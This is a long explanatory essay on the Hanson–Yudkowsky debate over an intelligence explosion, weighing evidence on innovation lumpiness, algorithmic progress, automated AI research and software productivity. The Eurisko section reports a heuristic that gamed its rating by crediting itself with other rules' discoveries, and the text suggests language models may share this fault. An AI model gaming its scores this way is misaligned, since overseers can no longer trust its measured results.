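Hanson gave five reasons of his own in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. More widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be of the rarest kind. He also argued that whatever first set humans apart raised the rate at which their numbers could grow, rather than immediately letting more of them survive. Farming and industry later raised that rate too, and he attributed all three changes to better ways of spreading innovations.

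His other three reasons came from the field of AI. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat had concluded that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew too little. Lenat had built Eurisko, the program whose design Yudkowsky most respected. And most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM did with its quiz-playing program Watson.

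The research on innovation is good evidence about what usually happens, but small improvements can still add up to a sudden result. A reader of *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Each improvement added nothing to the yield on its own, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as a case where one big innovation held much of the value, but thinks such cases are rare.

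That post was partly a reply to Yudkowsky's remarks about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games and played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that centuries of human knowledge are no barrier to a machine. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

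He also suggested a test using citations. In most disciplines, citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way, once adjusted for the field's average. If machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few large insights, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson predicted that they would not. He acknowledged that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however large the best discovery was, but he thought this was unlikely to matter.

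### What has happened since

People who have reviewed the debate disagree about who did better, partly because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made many predictions that are easy to check. Hanson clearly did better on hardware. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a person, and in 2013 he wrote that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". Modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers ran neural networks, an old idea, on graphics chips. Developers have used vastly more compute since then.

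Yudkowsky's defenders answer with a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 might have needed years to find a good use for a roomful of today's chips. But if someone had sent them the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they might have made rapid progress with the machines they already had.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people enter common-sense facts by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance, and the leading models do not use Cyc. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

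Content turned out to matter a great deal. Language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, whereas Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could do without much of that knowledge. But they absorb it in months, much faster than the slow accumulation Hanson had in mind. In that respect, a training run resembles the stage of Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI absorbs the world's knowledge in a few weeks, except that several companies can do it. Dependence on data might still limit the next stage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

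Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did once there were roads, filling stations and repair shops to suit them. Yudkowsky thought AI designs would vary too much for one project's improvements to help another. The field has since converged on transformers, and a better transformer can help with text, speech and images.

The trained models themselves are harder to share. Developers often train a new base model from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their numbers, but usually only if both began as copies of the same network. Companies reuse their own models more. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from later training alone. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs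 of a large one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute.

It is less clear who was right about the size of the steps. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated AI from human level. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred small ways, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Others reply that most of the improvement came from extra compute and the work of using it. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had turned out even further to his side of the debate than he had argued, because such a simple network learned so many different tasks. Choosing between these accounts requires measuring how much each change contributed.

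### Splitting the gains into individual innovations

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which innovations were responsible, measuring each by how much compute it saves.

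The researchers first took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. They also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. Together, all the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested still brought the total to only about 76-fold.

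Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the networks larger. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between about 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable numbers. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more text, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Everything else cuts it by a factor of 2.6, for a combined reduction of about 3,360-fold.

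Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, so that every tenfold gain counts the same. By this measure, progress is very lumpy. The switch to transformers provides 72 per cent of the total, and Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88 per cent. Their total is smaller than 22,000-fold by a factor of about 6.5, and many small innovations may account for the difference. Even if they accounted for all of it, the two large changes would still provide about seven-tenths of the progress.

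The exact shares are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used so little compute that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues add that nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, as people have with transformers, so the real gap between the two could be smaller. The transformer also may not count as one insight, since its designers combined several existing ideas, including the attention mechanism at its centre. Hanson could fairly call that a rearrangement.

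Even so, the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales weakens the case for a brilliant team in a basement. The transformer is only modestly better on small computers, so researchers with the paper and the machines of 2008 would have gained much less from it than developers do today. They might not have noticed how important it was. Cunningham and colleagues argue that automated research faces the same limit, because a leap in algorithms cannot produce arbitrarily large advances until a developer has the training compute to exploit them. They call the evidence that past progress favoured large scale conclusive, but the experiments are too small to justify that claim.

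Running the same idea with more compute can also produce rapid measured progress, even when nobody has new ideas. Mixture-of-experts, for example, is a technique in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use it, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

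Another experiment found more support for Hanson. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same period. They trained small models on these combinations and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At the largest compute budget they tried, better text helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Much of the improvement in the text came from collecting more of the web and training filters to select useful pages.

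The gains overlap a good deal. Patel and Han's combined estimate of 57 per cent a year amounts to about a 15-fold gain over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold. They also warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer. The biggest advance therefore came before the period Patel and Han studied. If progress comes from a rare change of architecture followed by years of work on content, Hanson and Yudkowsky would each be partly right. But the transformer did not give its inventors the lead that Yudkowsky's scenario requires. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and their competitors built on it. A company that made such a discovery today might keep it secret.

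### Christiano's middle position

Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world very quickly, but he expects less of a jump. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that does some job extremely well, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and that one will already have large effects. Even his "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for one that doubles in 15 years.

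Christiano has his own explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so they remained bad at both. Our ancestors improved quickly once selection began to favour these abilities. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so he thinks they are less likely to leave a huge, easy gain for one team to stumble upon.

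Yudkowsky suspected that minds have sharp thresholds. At the live debate, he said that dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 per cent of him. He and Hanson agreed that brain emulation would work like this, but language models have not worked this way. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, and its successors became useful for one kind of work after another while still failing at much else. If the extrapolation is right, even the transformer's advantage over older designs grew over several years as training budgets grew.

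The leader can get far ahead even if smaller versions come first. Yudkowsky described a project that is only seven days ahead of its nearest rival but gains a decisive lead because its AI improves enormously in that week. Christiano's argument makes such a week less likely, but it does not rule out a decisive lead that builds up over a year.

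## Whether engineering talent limits software progress

Whether the next improvements to AI come as a few large insights or as thousands of small ones, somebody has to find them and make them work. Some sceptics expect an intelligence explosion to stall at this point, because few people can do such work well and AI cannot do all of it for them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Better AI needs better software.
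2. Good software needs skill that few people have.
3. AI speeds up the work only if it adds more of that skill than it uses up.
4. The parts of the work that AI cannot do set the pace of the whole.

Both sides can accept that an intelligence explosion would require better software. Using AI to write it takes up experienced people's time, because they have to tell the AI what to do, check its work and fix its mistakes. Suppose an engineer would need ten hours to write a program herself. She saves eight hours if she can check the AI's version in two, but loses two if it has a subtle fault that takes her twelve hours to find. The net effect varies from job to job and changes as models improve.

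The claims about scarce skill and about the slowest part of the work are harder to judge. Both are much older than language models.

### Brooks on coordination and difficulty

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers of the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people need time to learn the project before they are much use, and they have to coordinate with everyone whose work is connected to theirs. If each of n people must coordinate with all the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A group of 10 has 45 pairs, and a group of 100 has 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

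Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". Managers avoid most of the links by dividing the work. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, they need only 495 links. But the software then has to divide just as neatly, and some work cannot be divided. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved. The entry for *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, also describes the law as incomplete and refers readers to the "bazaar", the loose style of open-source projects that many volunteers build together.

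Eleven years later, *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty is working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a machine. In a payroll program, the tax rules and their exceptions are essential, while an awkward language or a slow computer is accidental. Most of the large gains until then had come from removing accidental difficulty, so Brooks doubted that any single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

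Brooks called a difficulty "essential" if it belongs to the problem itself, so the term doesn't imply that only people can handle it. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, doesn't help a programmer who has misunderstood the tax rules. A language model may help, because it can propose a design or list an exception that the programmer forgot. Brooks had a good reason to expect limited gains from better programming languages, but it applies less well to a tool that also works on the essential difficulties.

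### How much better the best programmers are

The usual evidence for a huge gap between programmers is an experiment that Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant reported in 1968. They gave twelve experienced programmers the same problems. On one problem, the slowest programmer took 28 times as long to debug as the fastest. The result helped establish the popular belief in the "ten-times programmer".

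The 28-fold ratio is a poor measure of talent. Sackman and his colleagues wanted to compare working at a computer terminal with handing in jobs to run later. The ratio mixes people who used these different methods and different programming languages. It also depends on just two people, one of whom may have done unusually badly that week. A ratio of best to worst tends to grow with the size of the group, even when the spread of talent stays the same, and it is of little use for comparing the best programmers with ordinary ones.

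Speed is also the wrong measure of whether talent limits progress. If the best engineer is only ten times as fast as an ordinary one, ten ordinary engineers or ten copies of an ordinary AI might make up the difference, apart from the effort of coordinating them. Talent is a firmer limit if the best engineers do things that no number of ordinary ones could, such as seeing that a whole line of experiments is pointless. A timed debugging exercise can't show whether they do.

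### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, while the rest takes as long as before. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to research when AI does part of it. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

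Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of that work eight times faster. That part now takes 10 hours, but people still need 20 hours for the rest. The whole project takes 30 hours, so it is only about 3.3 times faster.

| Share of the work AI does | How much faster AI does it | How much faster the whole job goes |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Instantly | 1.5 times |
| 80 per cent | 8 times | 3.3 times |
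| 80 per cent | Instantly | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | Instantly | 10 times |
| 95 per cent | Instantly | 20 times |
| 99 per cent | Instantly | 100 times |

Brooks makes the same calculation in *No Silver Bullet*. Removing all accidental difficulty would make engineers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the point to AI research. When AI does 95 per cent of a process, the remaining 5 per cent, which may consist of taste, creativity or bureaucracy, can limit its speed. But the limit shown in the table is still 20 times the original speed, enough to do a year's research in about 18 days. A sceptic can rule out a dramatic acceleration only if the human share is large and stays large.

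The share of the work that people still do may well shrink. Each time AI takes over half of that share, the ceiling on the speedup doubles, and it disappears if AI takes over everything. People can also change how they work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. A researcher who needs a week to code each experiment thinks hard before choosing one. If AI can code an experiment in an hour, she can try ten and compare the results, so she needs less judgement for each discovery, though she does need the compute to run all ten.

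GovAI cites a theoretical model in which an intelligence explosion happens even though some tasks stay hard to automate, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. But the evidence is indirect, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow the rest.

### Copying the workers

The main reply to the talent argument is that developers can copy AI workers. Each human researcher takes decades to train, but a developer that has trained one AI model can run many copies of it. GovAI relies on this copying to argue that AI could expand the research workforce from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions.

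OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. GovAI allows for an error of about tenfold in either direction, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 researchers signed the paper, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

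The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all the chips that OpenAI uses to run models, including those that now serve customers. But a developer doesn't need millions of researchers for copying to matter. Even one per cent of the lowest estimate is 20,000 researchers, probably more than any AI company employs.

Copying also weakens Brooks's law. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that a new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others and use their code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively. Coordination would still limit that number. A million copies could form about 500 billion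 pairs, so a developer would need some way to divide the work, prevent repetition and combine the results.

Copies share their blind spots, too. Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human teams, and better coordination tools should let more copies work usefully at once. The limit therefore rises as AI improves, but hardly anyone has studied how fast. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

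A more basic weakness of the copying reply is that copying multiplies only the skills a model already has. GovAI notes that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so smarter models could speed up research by more than a head count implies. For the same reason, millions of copies should count for less until the models are very good.

### Narayanan on the work between tasks

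Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks a job involves more than the tasks anyone can list. In a 2025 note that Willison quoted, he asked readers whether they could divide their own job into well-defined tasks so that automating all of them would automate the job. He suspected that most would say no, and that people find this plausible only for jobs they understand less well. As far as he knew, nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet their number was growing.

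Narayanan applied this view to software in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Software engineers first decide what to build, which includes understanding customers and writing a specification. Then they write and debug the code. Finally they deliver it, which means testing and maintaining it, fitting it into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging made up about a third of the work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did this third instantly would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the gain could be smaller, because deciding what to build and delivering it arguably take more work as coding gets easier.

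Hanson's evidence is mostly about employment rather than the speed of software progress. He notes that successive waves of programming tools each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while the number of software engineers grew roughly 10,000-fold. People were clearly still needed, but the world also produced far more software.

An AI developer's own research also involves less of the work he expects to last. A script for an experiment has no customers, and nobody has to maintain it for ten years. Somebody should still understand the code that controls a company's training runs, and this will take people's time for as long as the company requires it. That limit is partly a choice, because a company in a hurry could drop the requirement at some risk.

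Deciding what to build is more likely to remain a limit. Narayanan argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, and that nobody knows how to test creativity. His team also found that the accuracy of models released over about two years rose dramatically, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He calls his ideas about creativity hypotheses, and he concedes that AI might greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, because both are easy to check. That concession matters because a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on efficiency.

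### Lambert on losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI can do a lot of narrow research, but he questions how much of the gain carries over from one model to the next. An AI agent can run many experiments to lower a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert writes that the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else.

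According to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Lambert also expects returns to fall steeply as more agents are added, because agents tend to produce similar solutions and people still have to supervise them. He sees a precedent in AutoML, earlier software that searched automatically for better model designs but did not much change how top researchers spent their days.

In a related objection posted on the social network X, Cindy Wu argued that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what they want and that the AI cannot cheat on. She considers this most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that good scores already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open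 mathematical problems it solves. He adds that good learning methods tend to be useful beyond the tasks they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and both now help in many other fields.

Patel's examples are encouraging, but they include only changes that succeeded. Many other changes improve one score and nothing else, and people have had to distinguish them from changes that help more broadly. A measure that works well while researchers choose the changes may also stop working when thousands of agents search for any way to raise it.

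Better agents may not have the repetition and narrow focus of present ones. The delay in finding out whether a model is useful in general may be harder to remove, since some of that evidence comes only from people using it. Even so, losses do not by themselves prevent an explosion, because a developer that loses half of every gain can still speed up if the other half outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

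### Picking the easy gains first

Another objection is that AI takes the easy improvements and then gets stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower apples, while people can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

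where λ is the share within the robot's reach, and h and a measure how much searching people and robots have done.

Suppose the tree began with 100 apples, 60 of them within the robot's reach, and people have already picked half at every height. That leaves 30 low apples and 20 high ones. The robot picks all 30 low apples, a big jump in progress, but a second robot of the same kind finds none left to pick. People then carry on as before, picking the same fraction of the remaining apples each month. In this model, each new AI brings a one-time gain but doesn't permanently speed up progress.

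Cunningham and Shetty have some evidence for this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

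A public contest to train a model like GPT-2 as fast as possible shows a similar difference. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by replacing slow code and combining two operations on the chip. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when the record was still 31 minutes and gains were much easier to find.

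Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 could add about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem, though elsewhere they put it at about a month. Under either estimate, running an agent twice would not double its contribution.

But the model describes a lasting limit only if the robots stop growing, and at least in mathematics, their reach grew very quickly. In a note published in April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" and that the next big advance might solve a few more. By November, Patel was describing OpenAI's GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but still unable to do his video editor's job.

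In AI research, more capable agents can also help build still more capable ones. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The process becomes explosive if each doubling of that length leads to improvements that more than double it again in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents to find. If the next improvements are much too hard for them, people would have to find those improvements before the process could continue.

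### Which skill has to be scarce

People who say that engineering talent limits AI may mean typing code, engineering, or choosing what to try. Typing code, or turning a settled design into a working program, is no longer scarce at the leading developers, where AI writes most of the code.

Engineering includes fitting the parts of a large system together, keeping a training run going, and finding out why a run failed. AI now does much of this work too. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark wrote that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, might take a person a few hours, and that AI systems can now do them. According to GovAI, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But developers can usually check whether a repair has worked, which makes debugging a good skill to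 train models on. The shortage of engineers is therefore likely to ease as models improve.

Choosing what to try means deciding which idea to test next and what the result implies. The talent argument depends on this ability being scarce, and staying scarce in machines. It may be extremely scarce among people. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". If AI never learns to choose well, those few people could still determine how fast the field advances, although each could test far more ideas than before. An AI that did learn could be copied, which would make the ability plentiful.

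GovAI cites studies in which AI systems predicted better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. Picking the best idea from a list is easier than coming up with the list. Narayanan's team is testing the harder ability by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a fairly open-ended research problem that people have solved but not yet published. The researchers who spent months on the problem then judge what the agents produce.

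## What past gains in software and economic productivity show

Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the 1950s, and each generation of tools has helped them build the next, but this has not set off runaway improvement. Hanson began the main part of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by asking why AI should be different. In the posts they later collected, he pointed out that tools often improve one another in cycles, and that conditions occasionally favour a burst of mutual improvement, which usually ends quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have changed the world economy's growth rate substantially and for long.

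### Compilers, languages and libraries

Before compilers, programmers wrote machine instructions more or less one at a time. IBM's Fortran language, released in 1957, cut the number of statements in a typical program by a factor of about 20. Programmers' output rose by less, because they still had to work out what the program should do. Brooks wrote in 1986 that most observers credited high-level languages such as Fortran with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, though nobody had measured the gain properly.

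Libraries, ready-made code that many programs share, are even harder to assess because hardly anyone writes the same large program with and without them. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarked that people who describe progress in computing usually give little weight to better programming tools. One reader disagreed, comparing modern work in old Fortran to mowing a lawn with tweezers.

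Compilers also make the finished program run faster. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, assumed that 36 years of work on optimisation had made typical programs about four times as fast. That is a doubling every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year, while hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year.

A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can run it on its own code. Yudkowsky used this case to show why self-improvement can fizzle. An ordinary optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing what the program does. Run on itself, it yields a faster compiler that produces exactly the same code as before, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that searches for improvements until its time runs out. A faster version would find a few more. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and each gain leads to another one-fifth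 as large, the total is

20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 25 per cent

and no number of further passes will get beyond that. The feedback is real, but its reproduction number is only 0.2.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

The engineer Douglas Engelbart ran something close to a real version of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that improves its own tools in private. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco their first mouse, along with hypertext, interactive text editing and videoconferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

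Hanson found this instructive because Engelbart knew long before others what the tools would look like, yet they did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled through time to see a modern computer. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use those tools.

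Yudkowsky thought the tools helped with only a small part of the work. A word processor saves retyping, but most of the effort of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of that effort by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a company makes 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its total progress by only half a per cent.

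Yudkowsky had put the benefit of a computer at about 10 per cent. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains people could reinvest in making still better tools.

Engelbart's story doesn't show which of them was right, since he would have failed under either explanation. It is also an imperfect test of UberTool, because he shared his inventions and never suggested that his team might take over the world. But the two explanations have different implications for AI. If the tools failed because they left the thinking to people, the precedent is much weaker evidence about tools that can do some of the thinking. If they failed because they lacked thousands of small insights from a wide community, a company would still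 need those insights, and would have to get them from outsiders or from a very large number of its own AIs.

### Why Eurisko stalled

In the early 1980s Doug Lenat's program Eurisko went further than Engelbart's tools, because it could change its own methods. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and some of these could suggest new ones by acting on any heuristic in the program, including one another. Eurisko started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat applied it to chip design and to Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Eurisko became Traveller champion without having played a human before.

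Eurisko then stalled, as its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, even though Lenat pruned the bad heuristics. Yudkowsky attributed this to how Eurisko altered its rules, which was either blindly, as mutation does, or by following other simple rules. He thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. Lenat decided that Eurisko had too little knowledge about the world, and went on to build Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had passed over it.

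Lenat also reported that one heuristic earned a high rating by adding its name as a discoverer of other heuristics' successes. Eurisko could not reliably tell better rules from rules that merely scored well, a difficulty Cindy Wu later raised about AI research in general.

Eurisko shows that a program can rewrite its own rules without setting off an intelligence explosion, but it is a poor guide to how far present systems can go. Whichever diagnosis of its failure is correct, language models have much less of the problem, because they contain a great deal of knowledge and can often identify which changes are worth trying. They may still have the fault of Eurisko's false discoverer, the rule that raised its own score by being listed as a discoverer of things other rules had found.

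### Does hardware drive software?

Hanson had another reason to doubt self-improving software. He observed that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms, the step-by-step methods programs use to solve problems, seemed to have improved at a similar rate. The similarity is odd because hardware is made by huge companies with large research departments, while algorithms come from many small groups of specialists who copy one another.

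He thought the best explanation was that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers cannot explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later added that people might already know methods that outperform current ones only on bigger machines. In either case, faster hardware would bring better software almost automatically, and clever software on fixed hardware would have less room to improve itself.

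Some of Hanson's evidence came from a then-unfinished study by the researcher Katja Grace. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for about half of that. Progress was mostly gradual from year to year.

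She warned that people tend to notice the algorithms that improve fastest. A White House advisory report illustrated the power of algorithms with a production-planning problem that became 43 million times faster to solve in 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better software a factor of about 43,000. In the logic competitions, where the organisers collected results as they went along, programs improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year.

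In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid cherry-picking by going through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

The speedup from a better sorting method grows with the length of the list. A simple method needs about n² steps to sort n items, and a good one needs about n × log₂ n. The good method is therefore about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

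| Size of the problem | Typical (median) improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 1 million items | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 billion items | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |

Nearly half the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because someone replaced a hopelessly slow method with a practical one. Improvements were large and infrequent, whereas Grace had found a fairly smooth curve, partly because Sherry and Thompson's definition excludes the small refinements that add up in a chess program. They also found that discoveries had slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the families already known. Some algorithms may have reached their mathematical limit, and others may have become harder to improve.

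This evidence partly supports Hanson's hypothesis. Bigger computers let people tackle bigger problems, where better algorithms are worth more. But half of the algorithm families barely improved, even though the same faster computers were available for all of them, so hardware may be necessary for much software progress but is not sufficient.

In AI, too, compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown at similar rates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved between twofold and sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the transformer's advantage increases with scale, suggest that growing compute budgets may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Yet compute, money and the number of researchers all grew together, so the history can't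 show what would happen if one of them stopped growing. Hanson proposed a better test. Processors that do one thing at a time had stopped getting much faster, while parallel chips, which do many things at once, had not. He therefore expected algorithms suited to parallel chips to keep improving while progress in serial algorithms slowed. The success of neural networks, which suit parallel chips, fits this prediction, but it is a single case.

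### Ideas that get harder to find

Hardware itself has become harder to improve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They then divide the growth rate by that number to get research productivity for various industries, products and firms.

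Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, a figure reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and his colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked.

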